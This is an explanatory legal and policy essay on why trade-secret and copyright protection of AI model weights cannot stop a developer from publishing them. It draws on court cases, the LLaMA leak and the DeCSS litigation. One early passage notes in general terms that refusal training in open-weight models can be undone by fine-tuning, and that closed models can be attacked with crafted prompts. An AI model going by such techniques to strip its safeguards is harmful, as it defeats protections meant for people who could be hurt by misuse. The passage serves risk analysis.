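# Why Property Rights in AI Model Weights Do Not Stop Developers from Publishing Them

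## Model weights and the rights that protect them

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. A developer that keeps its weights secret can rely with some confidence on trade-secret law to stop others from taking or copying them, but copyright is a much less certain basis for doing so. Both are exclusive rights, meaning legal powers to forbid others from using or copying something. The holder may enforce, license or give up these rights, and neither right requires the holder to keep anything secret. If a model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks, these rights help with containment, which means keeping that capability from people who would misuse it. They help only while the developer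 wants containment, because a developer that prefers to publish its weights may do so unless some other law forbids it.

### What a developer gives up when it publishes weights

A weights file is a very long list of numbers. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024), a law article by a computer scientist and an intellectual-property scholar, paraphrases one entry as an instruction that a certain matrix in the model's third layer should contain the values 0.1, 1.2 and so on. A large model has billions of these values. Training software, rather than an engineer, sets each one by running the model on a vast number of examples and adjusting the values until the outputs come closer to what the developer wants. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, but developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the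 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts.

Most users never handle a model's weights. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface), and the developer's computers run the model and send back only the answer. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, under any licence and with or without the code and training data. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale that runs from models no outsider can query, such as Google's Flamingo, through chat applications and APIs, to downloadable models such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, and finally to projects that also publish their data and training code. For containment, the most important step on this scale is the one at which the weights leave the developer's machines.

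Until it publishes the weights, a developer can monitor requests for signs of misuse, ban accounts, and run filters that block dangerous requests or answers even where the model would have complied. It can also withdraw or repair a version for every user at once. All of these controls depend on traffic passing through the developer's servers. *AI Model Weights*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), states that developers who publish give up both control over their users and the ability to see what those users do. The French company Mistral AI, for instance, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party can shut off distribution.

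The protections that survive publication are those the developer built into the weights, mainly training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues find this training much easier to undo in an open-weight model, because a user can fine-tune it (train it a little further on examples they choose) until it stops refusing. Closed models can be attacked too, through cleverly worded prompts or through the fine-tuning that some developers sell via an API, but a developer that spots such an attack on its own servers can respond to it. A more promising defence for open weights is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model's dangerous capabilities are weaker to begin with. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering resisted malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove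 some useful knowledge.

Publication is also irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers, but anyone determined can find a copy that somebody else saved or reposted. The developer cannot make users install a corrected version either. Takedown requests cannot reach someone running a small model on a laptop, but NTIA says they may work better for very large models, since people tend to run those in commercial data centres, where a company can receive the request.

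This does not make publishing weights a mistake in general. A clinic can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to anyone, speakers of a neglected language can adapt a model to their language, and outside researchers can examine models for flaws. Bengio and colleagues accept that these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous.

### Marginal risk

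To judge a release, then, one has to ask how much danger it adds. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. NTIA breaks the comparison into three conditions, all of which a risk must meet to count as marginal:

- it is greater for models with widely available weights than for comparable models without them;
- it is greater than the risk from other technology, such as a search engine, or from less capable AI;
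- it comes from models not yet released, over and above those already public.

Publishing a model that can explain how to culture a dangerous bacterium adds almost no risk if a textbook explains it equally well, however alarming the model's answer looks. Publication adds a lot of risk if the only other sources are closed models whose filters catch most such requests.

The concept guards against panic over capabilities that are already widely available, but it has two weaknesses. First, the evidence tends to come late because, as NTIA concedes, researchers mostly study models that are already out, which tells them rather little about what the next release would add. Second, Bengio and colleagues warn that releases which each look acceptable can add up to a substantial increase in total risk. If ten releases in a row each raise the likelihood of some harm by a tenth over the previous level,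 every developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as small, yet the likelihood ends up about 2.6 times where it began. Comparing each release with what is already public allows this increase, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. NTIA also warns against reading the test as permission to distribute an unsafe model merely because equally unsafe ones exist.

### Trade secrets

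Trade-secret law is the stronger of the two legal protections for unpublished weights. *§1839. Definitions* (2021), in title 18 of the U.S. Code, gives the federal definition of a trade secret, which has three elements. First, it must be business, scientific, technical or similar information, in any form, including formulas, compilations, programs and codes. Second, the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Third, the information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

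Unpublished weights fit trade secret law well because they are technical information in electronic form, and a competitor that obtained them would avoid the cost of training. In Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), the legal scholar Camilla Hrdy writes that weights can "potentially" be trade secrets and that AI companies already treat them that way. The requirement most likely to cause trouble is that the owner take reasonable measures to keep the information secret. *A Practical Guide to Protecting AI Models with Trade Secrets* (Ghiam and Pauling, 2025) recommends encryption, access only for staff whose jobs require it, confidentiality clauses in employment contracts, and a procedure for making departing employees return or destroy what they hold. Selling access to a model does not necessarily end the secrecy of its weights. Hrdy reports that courts give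 great deference to passwords, other cybersecurity measures and contractual terms of use, though information that a user can extract with a few simple prompts has a much weaker claim to protection. An open-weight release, however, ends the secrecy on which the right depends.

The statute forbids misappropriation, which can mean acquiring, disclosing or using a secret. A person breaks the law by acquiring a secret if they know, or have reason to know, that it was obtained by "improper means", which includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one. A person also breaks the law by disclosing or using someone else's secret without the owner's consent if they got it improperly, or knew or should have known that it came from a thief or from someone bound to secrecy.

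Trade-secret law permits reverse engineering and independent derivation, so a second developer that trains an equally dangerous model independently has not misappropriated anything. The legality of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is disputed. In *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*, Hrdy discusses OpenAI's accusation that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its model this way. She notes that although reverse engineering is generally lawful, courts in software cases have found improper means where someone obtained secrets through advanced techniques such as data scraping, especially in violation of explicit terms of use. Trade-secret law therefore protects the weights file fairly well but gives less protection to the model's capability.

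### Copyright

Copyright would add a second layer of protection, which does not depend on secrecy. The U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* gives the copyright owner the exclusive rights "to do and to authorize" certain acts. The ones that matter for weights are reproducing the work, preparing derivative works (a fine-tuned version might be one), and distributing copies to the public. The others, public performance and display, have little bearing on a file of numbers.

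It is doubtful, however, that weights qualify for copyright at all. American law requires a human author. The federal appeals court in Washington confirmed this when Stephen Thaler tried to register a machine-made picture, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, as the New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* recounts. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to weights. People choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the actual numbers. They also object that copyright does not extend to a procedure, system or method of operation, and weights look purely functional. Courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, which no human can comfortably read either, but Henderson and Lemley argue that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote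 the weights. The software that runs a model is a better candidate for copyright, but that copyright gives the developer little control over the weights, because other software can usually run them too.

That argument is persuasive, though it isn't settled law. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters is enough to make the trainer an author. In Europe, Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI Models Weights Protected Databases* (2024) raises similar doubts about authorship and function, but suggests that weights might be protected by the EU's separate database right, which the United States lacks. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) addresses a different dispute that people sometimes confuse with this one, whether weights contain unlawful copies of the books and pictures in the training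 data. The two disputes overlap because a developer could try to claim copyright in its weights by arguing that they store text it owns. Henderson and Lemley observe that this argument would help authors who are suing AI companies on the theory that models store their text.

In practice, developers rely on secrecy. In its summary, Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* cites fierce competition for engineers and the scarcity of other intellectual-property protection for AI as reasons.

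### How the rights work when an employee copies the file

Suppose an engineer copies the weights of an unreleased model that is very good at finding flaws in other people's software, and gives them to a rival company. The engineer broke a duty of secrecy, so the developer has a straightforward claim for misappropriation. If weights were copyrightable, the unauthorised copy would also infringe copyright.

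The law also binds the rival if its managers asked for the file or had reason to know where it came from, and it binds anyone they pass the file to who has the same knowledge. Proving this can be hard. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over confidential information about its Grok chatbot, and in June 2026 a federal judge permanently dismissed the case. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to divulge secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports the judge's reasoning that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. A rival with a complete weights file on its servers would find it harder to defend itself.

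Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings*, the owner of a trade secret may sue, and the Attorney General may separately seek an injunction. Of the court's powers, which are set out in the full text of the chapter reproduced by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the most useful for containment is an injunction against actual or threatened misappropriation. The court can also order active steps to protect the secret if necessary. Apple requested such an injunction in August 2026, asking the court to bar two former employees and OpenAI from accessing, acquiring, using or disclosing its secrets, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026).

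In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can go further and have federal officers seize the drive before the rival hears of the case. The developer must show, among other things, that the rival would evade an ordinary order and would hide or destroy the material if warned. Unless both sides agree otherwise, the court then keeps the drive offline until a hearing, which is normally held within seven days. If no other copy exists, this is about as close as a private lawsuit can come to physically containing a dangerous weights file.

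The court can also award the developer its losses and the rival's unjust gains, plus up to twice that sum if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, which carry up to 10 years in prison for theft of trade secrets, or up to 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. A company convicted of theft of trade secrets faces a fine of up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater, and that value includes the development costs it avoided. If the stolen file saved the rival $200 million in training costs, the maximum fine would be at least $600 million.

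These penalties are real, but there is little public evidence of anyone stealing model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents concerned AI chip technology, not model weights, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

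The remedies also protect commercial interests, which can conflict with containment. In exceptional cases, where an injunction would be unfair, the court may let the rival keep using the secret in return for a royalty. The royalty compensates the developer but leaves the rival with the capability. The developer can reach the same result by settling the suit and granting a licence. People whose computers might be attacked using the model have no claim of their own under the chapter, because its private right to sue belongs to the owner of the secret.

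## Why an exclusive right cannot bind its owner

The injunctions, seizures and damages that a court can order against a thief all presuppose a developer who objects to the copying. If the developer uploads the weights itself, nobody has wronged it and it has nobody to sue. The reasoning fits into three premises and a conclusion:

1. An exclusive right puts duties on everyone except its holder.
2. The holder may waive the right, meaning give it up voluntarily, in whole or in part.
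3. Publishing the protected thing is a waiver.
4. So the right cannot forbid its holder to publish.

The argument rests mainly on the premise about duties. A right that puts no duty on its holder cannot prohibit the holder from doing anything, including publishing. The premises about waiver imply that publication also ends or loosens everyone else's duties, which is worse for containment. A developer that used its own model recklessly would keep its claims against thieves, but publishing the model leaves strangers free to copy it.

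### Claims, liberties and powers

Lawyers use the word "right" for several different legal relations. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated them in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), and three of them matter for weights:

- A claim is a right that another person do something or refrain from it. Every claim has a matching duty. The developer's claim that a rival not steal its weights and the rival's duty not to steal them are one relation, described from its two ends.
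- A liberty is the absence of a duty. The developer is at liberty to run its model, or to delete it, if it owes nobody a duty not to.
- A power is the ability to change legal relations. By granting a licence, the developer turns a user's duty not to copy the weights into a liberty to copy them.

In Hohfeld's terms, an exclusive right consists of a claim against every other person, together with powers to sell, license or give up those claims. None of these puts a duty on the holder, in this case the developer. A duty that the developer owed only to itself would not bind it either, because the developer could cancel it. Thomas Hobbes made the same point about sovereigns in *Leviathan* (1651), writing that nobody can be bound to himself, "because he that can bind can release".

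Copyright lets its owner stop others from publishing a work. Although it is worded as a right "to do and to authorize" certain acts, it does not exempt the owner from other laws that restrict publication. A novelist may own the copyright in a libellous novel, but the person it libels can still sue her for publishing it. Her freedom to publish depends on whether some other law forbids it. Likewise, a developer's exclusive right in model weights does not stop the developer from publishing them, and it is no defence against a law that forbids publication.

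Under federal criminal law, copying a trade secret is not theft if the owner authorised it beforehand, because the offence consists of taking or copying the secret without authorisation. The authorisation must come first, since prosecutors bring the charges and a victim cannot cancel a crime that has already happened.

### What publication does to each right

Publication ends a trade secret. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over the test data that pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they could sell their products. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data and objected that the agency could publish some of it and use it to judge competitors' applications. The Court held that a trade secret is property if state law treats it as property, and that the government must then pay for taking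 it.

The Court said that an owner who discloses a trade secret to the public, or to people with no duty to keep it confidential, loses the property right. It called the right to exclude others "central to the very definition of the property interest". Monsanto might still use its data after disclosure to develop new products or register old ones abroad, but the Court considered that irrelevant because the property's value lay in exclusive access.

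Monsanto was fighting a government's disclosure of its secrets without its consent, so the Court's remark about voluntary disclosure was background to the decision, but the law on that point was well established. Forty years earlier, a federal appeals court held in *Sandlin v. Johnson* that the discoverer's right in a secret ceases once he makes a general disclosure. The court added that the right ends only for the future, and that a continuing contract, such as a licensing agreement, might still bind the people who signed it. A developer that published its weights in June could presumably still sue a company that stole them in March, but only for the harm done before June.

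A developer can share its weights with a few universities under a duty of confidence and still keep the secret. But if it puts the file on a public website, it loses the secret against everyone, including its competitors and any hostile army.

Under *Monsanto*, a government that forces a developer to disclose its trade secrets may owe compensation. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes the one case in which a court struck down a whole statute on this ground, a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies reveal their formulas. But if the developer chooses to disclose the same information, trade-secret law gives nobody a claim.

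If copyright protects model weights, publishing them does not end that protection. A novelist who publishes a book keeps the copyright in it, and a developer could in theory post its weights with a notice reserving all rights. The developer waives rights through the licence it grants. Under a permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0, it remains the copyright owner but lets every recipient copy, alter and redistribute the weights, and use them for nearly any purpose. It keeps only minor rights, such as the right to require anyone who redistributes the weights to include the licence text. Under a licence with use restrictions, such as Meta's for Llama, the developer waives less.

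A developer that regrets a permissive licence is unlikely to be able to revoke it. Apache 2.0 makes its copyright grant perpetual and irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms. The MIT licence does not mention revocation, so a lawyer could argue that the owner may withdraw a permission it gave for free, but a court might well side with users who had relied on it. American law lets authors terminate copyright grants after 35 years, but it excludes works made for hire, which a company's weights probably are. The developer can stop distributing the file and license its next model under stricter terms, but neither step affects people who already have the old model.

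The premise that publication is a waiver understates its effect on trade secrets and overstates its effect on copyright. Publication destroys a trade secret right whether or not the owner meant to give anything up. Under copyright, the public may copy freely only after the owner grants a licence or clearly abandons the right.

This gap in the case for copyright does little to help containment. If Henderson and Lemley are right that nobody is the author of a weights file, the developer has no copyright to reserve. Musser takes the same view of authorship, and The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* concludes that contract drafting is the last real line of defence. But a contract binds only the people who accept it, and someone who gets the file from a friend may not have accepted one. If copyright does exist, only the developer that had just put the file online could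 enforce the notice.

### Whether ownership carries duties of its own

Anyone who thinks of ownership as a responsibility may doubt the premise about duties. A landowner cannot run a tannery that makes neighbouring houses unbearable to live in, because nuisance law gives neighbours a claim against unreasonable interference with the use of their land. The jurist Tony Honoré, in *Ownership* (1961), listed a duty to prevent harm among the standard elements of ownership, alongside the rights to possess, use and manage a thing.

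If Honoré is right, the premise is false of ownership as a whole but still true of the exclusive right, which is one element of ownership. A neighbour who wins a nuisance suit relies on her own claim, which she would also have against a tenant who rented the tannery. The trade-secret and copyright statutes give the public no such claim against the holder. Nuisance law is also poorly suited to software, because it mostly protects people's use of their land against what happens nearby, whereas someone who misuses published weights may live on another continent and have no connection with the developer.

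Trade-secret law makes some allowance for public safety, but only in favour of disclosure. Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, describes a common-law privilege that may protect a person who reveals a secret relevant to public health or safety, and a federal immunity for people who report suspected lawbreaking to officials. Sprankling proposes adding immunity for anyone who confidentially tells a designated official about an AI secret they have reason to think is dangerous. These rules free employees and other insiders from a duty of silence without imposing one on the owner.

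The law also limits how owners may get rid of things. These limits seem more relevant, because a developer that publishes its weights is giving something up. The common law generally allows an owner to abandon a movable object but not land. In *The Right to Abandon* (2010), the law professor Lior Strahilevitz questions the blanket ban on abandoning land. Abandonment can be an easy way to get property to someone who values it more, though it can also leave other people to clean up the mess.

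Eduardo Peñalver argues in *The Illusory Right to Abandon* (2010) that even the freedom to abandon movable objects is much narrower than lawyers suppose. An owner who wants to get rid of an old sofa has to leave it somewhere, and doing so is littering or trespass unless whoever controls that place agrees. Peñalver concludes that owners cannot escape the obligations that come with their possessions just by abandoning the objects.

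Peñalver's view offers a more promising basis for using property law to restrain a release, but it is still insufficient. The ban on abandoning land ensures that someone remains responsible for taxes and repairs, but a farmer who cannot abandon a field may still let everyone onto it. Similarly, a developer that publishes its weights keeps its own copy and gives up only the exclusion of others. American courts also allow owners to abandon a copyright outright. In *National Comics v. Fawcett* (1951), Judge Learned Hand accepted that an owner may do so by an overt act that shows the intention.

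Limits on destroying property would, if anything, work against containment. In *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust* (1975), a Missouri court stopped an executor from demolishing a sound house, although the owner's will ordered it. Strahilevitz, in *The Right to Destroy* (2005), thinks courts are too quick to overrule owners in such cases. Whether or not he is right, the public interest at stake is in preserving valuable things. A similar rule for weights would hinder the surest way to contain a dangerous model, which is to delete every copy before anyone else has one.

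### Vetoes in other hands

In Hohfeld's scheme, the developer would have a duty not to publish if someone else had a claim that it not publish, and several people might have such a claim.

Under trade-secret law, co-ownership makes publication easier. Sprankling gives the general rule that any one of several owners may disclose the secret, which ends it for all of them. Sprankling's example is a person who lawfully works out the formula for Coca-Cola and, having no drinks business to lose, threatens to publish it unless the company pays. Copyright rules vary by country. American law lets each co-owner grant non-exclusive licences without asking the others, provided it shares the profits, while British and German law generally require everyone's consent. A co-owner in Britain or Germany might therefore be able to veto publication, if weights turn out to be copyrightable there.

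An investor or a cloud provider can make a developer promise not to publish its weights, and Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI set conditions on the open-weight models that OpenAI may release. The usual reason for such a promise is commercial, since a partner that sells access to a model does not want to compete with a free copy. The partner can enforce the promise, but it can also sell its consent or choose not to enforce it. Courts often award only money for a broken contract. They sometimes order a party to keep a promise not to do something, but such an order helps here only if the partner gets it before the developer uploads the weights.

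A shareholder could complain that the company paid to train a model and then gave it away. American corporate law calls this waste, but defines it very narrowly, as an exchange so one-sided that no business person of sound judgment could think the company got adequate value in return. Otherwise courts defer to directors who act in good faith and inform themselves properly. Directors who publish a model can usually point to some commercial benefit, such as attracting engineers, and that will normally be enough. A waste claim is also about money, so it would not apply if the company sold the same dangerous model at a high price.

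### Authors whose work is in the weights

The strongest private right to block publication may belong to people whose work was in the training data. If a weights file contains a copy of a song, publishing the file also publishes the song, and the songwriter can object whatever rights the developer has in the rest of the file. Within a week of each other in November 2025, a court in London and a court in Munich reached opposite conclusions on whether weights contain such copies.

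GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI in Munich over nine song lyrics. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of the hit "Atemlos", made ChatGPT produce the words. The court compared the outputs with the originals and inferred that the model had memorised the lyrics. Since a user could get the lyrics back out, the court held that the model contained a reproduction of them. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes the judges' view that they did not need to decide how memorisation works in detail. Germany's copyright exception for text and data mining covered assembling the training data, but not storing lyrics in the trained model. The court ordered OpenAI to pay damages and to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in the model and its answers,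 with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

The London case came closer to blocking an open-weight release. Getty Images, a large picture library, sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* records that Getty wanted an injunction extending to the model itself. Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). That left a claim of secondary infringement, which concerns dealing in an "article" that is an infringing copy. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*, the judge accepted that an intangible thing such as an electronic file can be an article. But she did not accept that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy, finding that its weights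 "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*).

The rulings differ partly because the claimants tried to prove different things. GEMA showed that a model returned lyrics, sometimes word for word, and the court inferred that the weights contained them. Getty argued that a model is an infringing copy as soon as it exists because its makers copied pictures to train it. Getty lost because the finished model stored none of those pictures. An English court might decide differently if a model reproduced whole songs.

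The law remains unsettled. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik accuses the Munich court of stretching the meaning of "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope. Taylor Wessing notes that the US ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by book authors, did not analyse weights as copies and considered memorisation only for its effect on the market for the books.

The Munich court went further in GEMA's suit against the American music generator Suno. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* forbids Suno to store five songs and the refrain of a sixth in its model's parameters in Germany, or to offer a model containing them there. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered the same prompt 176 times for one song, but the court still held Suno responsible because the prompts were simple and the model determined the result. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright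 win in Germany* explains that offering the model was already an infringement. Such orders can keep a set of weights off the market in a whole country. GEMA can enforce the orders against Suno during an appeal if it puts up security of €150,000 for each.

Higher courts may overturn these rulings. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists OpenAI's case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, and Suno may also appeal. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the London judge let Getty challenge her ruling on infringing copies. According to Tobitt, she said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) records that Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

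The EU's highest court could settle the matter for Germany in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's suit over the Gemini chatbot, but it may well avoid the question. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advises the court to declare the questions about training inadmissible. It treats them as hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), confirms this advice, which the judges are free to reject.

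Even if the Munich orders survive every appeal, they would protect particular songs and would not restrict the model's other abilities. A developer whose model was very good at breaking into computer networks could buy a licence from GEMA, or retrain the model without the songs, and then publish it with that ability unchanged. GEMA might have nothing to object to in a model trained only on computer code, while a harmless songwriting assistant could contain many protected lyrics.

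Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests filters, licences and retraining as ways to comply. A downloaded model runs without the filters on its developer's servers, so the ruling probably burdens open-weight releases more than chatbots, but this burden does not depend on how dangerous the model is. The ruling is also limited geographically, since Hogan Lovells describes the order against OpenAI as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany.

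Authors also tend to act only after a model is available to the public. GEMA found its lyrics by prompting a product already on the market, a test that outsiders cannot run on an unreleased model. Getty sued in January 2023, months after Stability had put Stable Diffusion online. An injunction against the developer does not bring back the copies that other people have downloaded.

These rightsholders seem to want to be paid. Meese reports that GEMA intends to claim licence fees for training, for outputs and for users' later use of the outputs. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) reports that, just over a week before the Suno judgment, GEMA launched a licensed dataset of around 178,000 sound files for companies that build AI music tools. Getty announced a licensing deal with OpenAI in June 2026, which Gould describes in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (2026).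 The deal covers display, so it is weak evidence of what Getty would accept for training, but it hardly suggests that Getty is trying to keep AI models out of circulation. Seeking payment is legitimate, since getting authors paid is a large part of what copyright is for, but it means a developer can probably overcome the veto by paying for a licence.

### What survives of the argument

The premise about duties holds for exclusive rights but not for everything people call ownership, and the conclusion covers only the developer's own right. Someone else's right can block a release, but the premise about waiver applies to that person too. GEMA can grant a licence, Microsoft can consent, and a shareholder can settle. Each additional private right adds someone whose permission the developer needs, but does not oblige that person to refuse. Private rights therefore keep weights secret only while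 a holder wants them secret and is willing to sue.

A developer could give a veto over publication to someone who wants containment. For example, it might sign a contract with a safety institute promising not to publish any model above a certain level of capability, and agree in advance that the institute may seek an injunction. A court could well enforce that promise. But the institute could still release the developer from it, perhaps under pressure from a funder, and only public law can create a duty that no private party can waive. The developers keenest to publish a dangerous model are also the least likely to sign such a contract.

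## Meta's Llama: a leak, then publication under licence

Meta has both tried to restrict its Llama language models and published them. In February 2023 it shared the first model's weights with approved researchers only, and they leaked about a week later. From July 2023 it published the weights of new models itself, under licences that forbid certain uses. The leak tests how much an exclusive right helps an owner who wants to contain its weights. The licences raise the question of whether an owner can publish weights and still keep dangerous users away from them.

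### The leak

Meta announced LLaMA, as it then spelled the name, on 24 February 2023. The largest of its four versions had 65 billion weights. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes Meta's promise to grant access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society. Approved applicants received a copy of the weights, so Meta depended on each of them to keep the weights from spreading. The weights leaked on 3 March, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) recounts. A user of the anonymous message board 4chan had posted a BitTorrent link to them.

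Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the way Meta had released the model. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users quickly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests.

One of these requests is public. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, a contractor acting for Meta asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a script that fetched the weights from another server, and to take action against the account holder. The contractor stated that most or all of the copies other users had made of the project also infringed Meta's rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. These were the original project and its copies, not 403 separate sources of the weights.

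The notice is a copyright claim and does not mention trade secrets. It relies on a procedure in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, under which a host avoids liability for its users' copying if it promptly removes material when a copyright owner complains. If the user objects, the host restores the material after about two weeks unless the owner sues. No judge examines the claim before then, so Meta could get the repositories removed without showing that weights qualify for copyright. A lawsuit would have been riskier because the owner of an American work normally has to apply for registration and receive a decision before suing, and the Copyright Office might well have doubted that the weights had a human author.

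The takedowns made the weights harder to find, but people could still get them. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that several torrents offered the model, and that somebody had asked Meta to add a torrent link to its GitHub page. BitTorrent has no central host that Meta could send a notice to. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta was "in the worst place of all". The model was still relatively closed to the general public, but any malicious person who looked for it could get it.

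Three months later, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the leak had been predictable (US Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and what safeguards it had in place. They also complained that LLaMA would write a message from a fake son in trouble asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The letter contains little evidence of serious harm by that date. Its examples of actual use are automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that gave wrong and troubling answers. But Meta's takedown notices would have been no more effective if LLaMA had been much more dangerous.

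Microsoft had a similar experience in 2024 after publishing WizardLM 2 by mistake. It withdrew the model within hours because its staff had skipped a required test, but several people had already downloaded and reposted it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

### A secret that somebody else posts

Trade-secret law is usually the stronger protection for weights, but it gives the owner little help once a secret has spread across the internet, as a California case about DVDs shows.

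Film studios scrambled their DVDs with a system called CSS, and DVD player manufacturers received the keys under a duty of confidence. In October 1999, a program called DeCSS appeared online that undid the scrambling. Its presumed author, Jon Johansen of Norway, had apparently worked out the secret by taking apart a licensed company's software, which that company's terms forbade. In November, the industry's lawyers sent 66 letters demanding the program's removal from websites, and about 25 of the sites came down. In late December, the DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, sued the operators of every site it could identify. Programmers responded by handing out copies of the program at the courthouse and wearing T-shirts printed with parts of its code.

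The trial judge ordered the defendants to stop posting the program. The judge reasoned that if posting a secret online destroyed it, thieves would have every incentive to post secrets as quickly and widely as possible. One defendant, Andrew Bunner, appealed on free-speech grounds. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that such an order was compatible with free speech, assuming CSS was still a secret. It left the lower court to check that assumption.

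In *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal found that the evidence did not support the injunction and reversed the order, because hundreds of sites had posted the program before the association sued. The court reasoned that an injunction against disclosure cannot protect a secret that no longer exists.

Under the court's reasoning, a trade secret can survive an internet posting so obscure or short-lived that competitors never learn of it, which gives an owner a reason to act fast. The original thief may still owe damages. But the court refused to treat everyone who repeats a secret that has become widely known as a wrongdoer merely because they know how it got out. Otherwise, the judges wrote, the general public could in theory be liable for repeating something it had learned from the news.

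The judges also noticed that trade-secret law usually deals with a different kind of thief. A company that steals a rival's formula wants to keep it from everyone else, so the thief and the owner both have an interest in secrecy. The people who posted DeCSS wanted the whole world to have it. Quoting an earlier decision, the court acknowledged that an "anonymous (or judgment proof) defendant" can destroy a secret for good and leave nobody to hold liable. ("Judgment proof" means too poor to be worth suing.)

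The ruling has limits as a precedent because it concerned a preliminary order on a thin record, and the court stressed that it had not finally decided the merits. It also applied California's statute, although the federal definition of a trade secret is very similar. Still, its reasoning fits the LLaMA leak closely. An anonymous person posted the link, and copies spread within days to people who mostly had no relationship with Meta. The weights had been circulating for 17 days when GitHub received the notice of 20 March.

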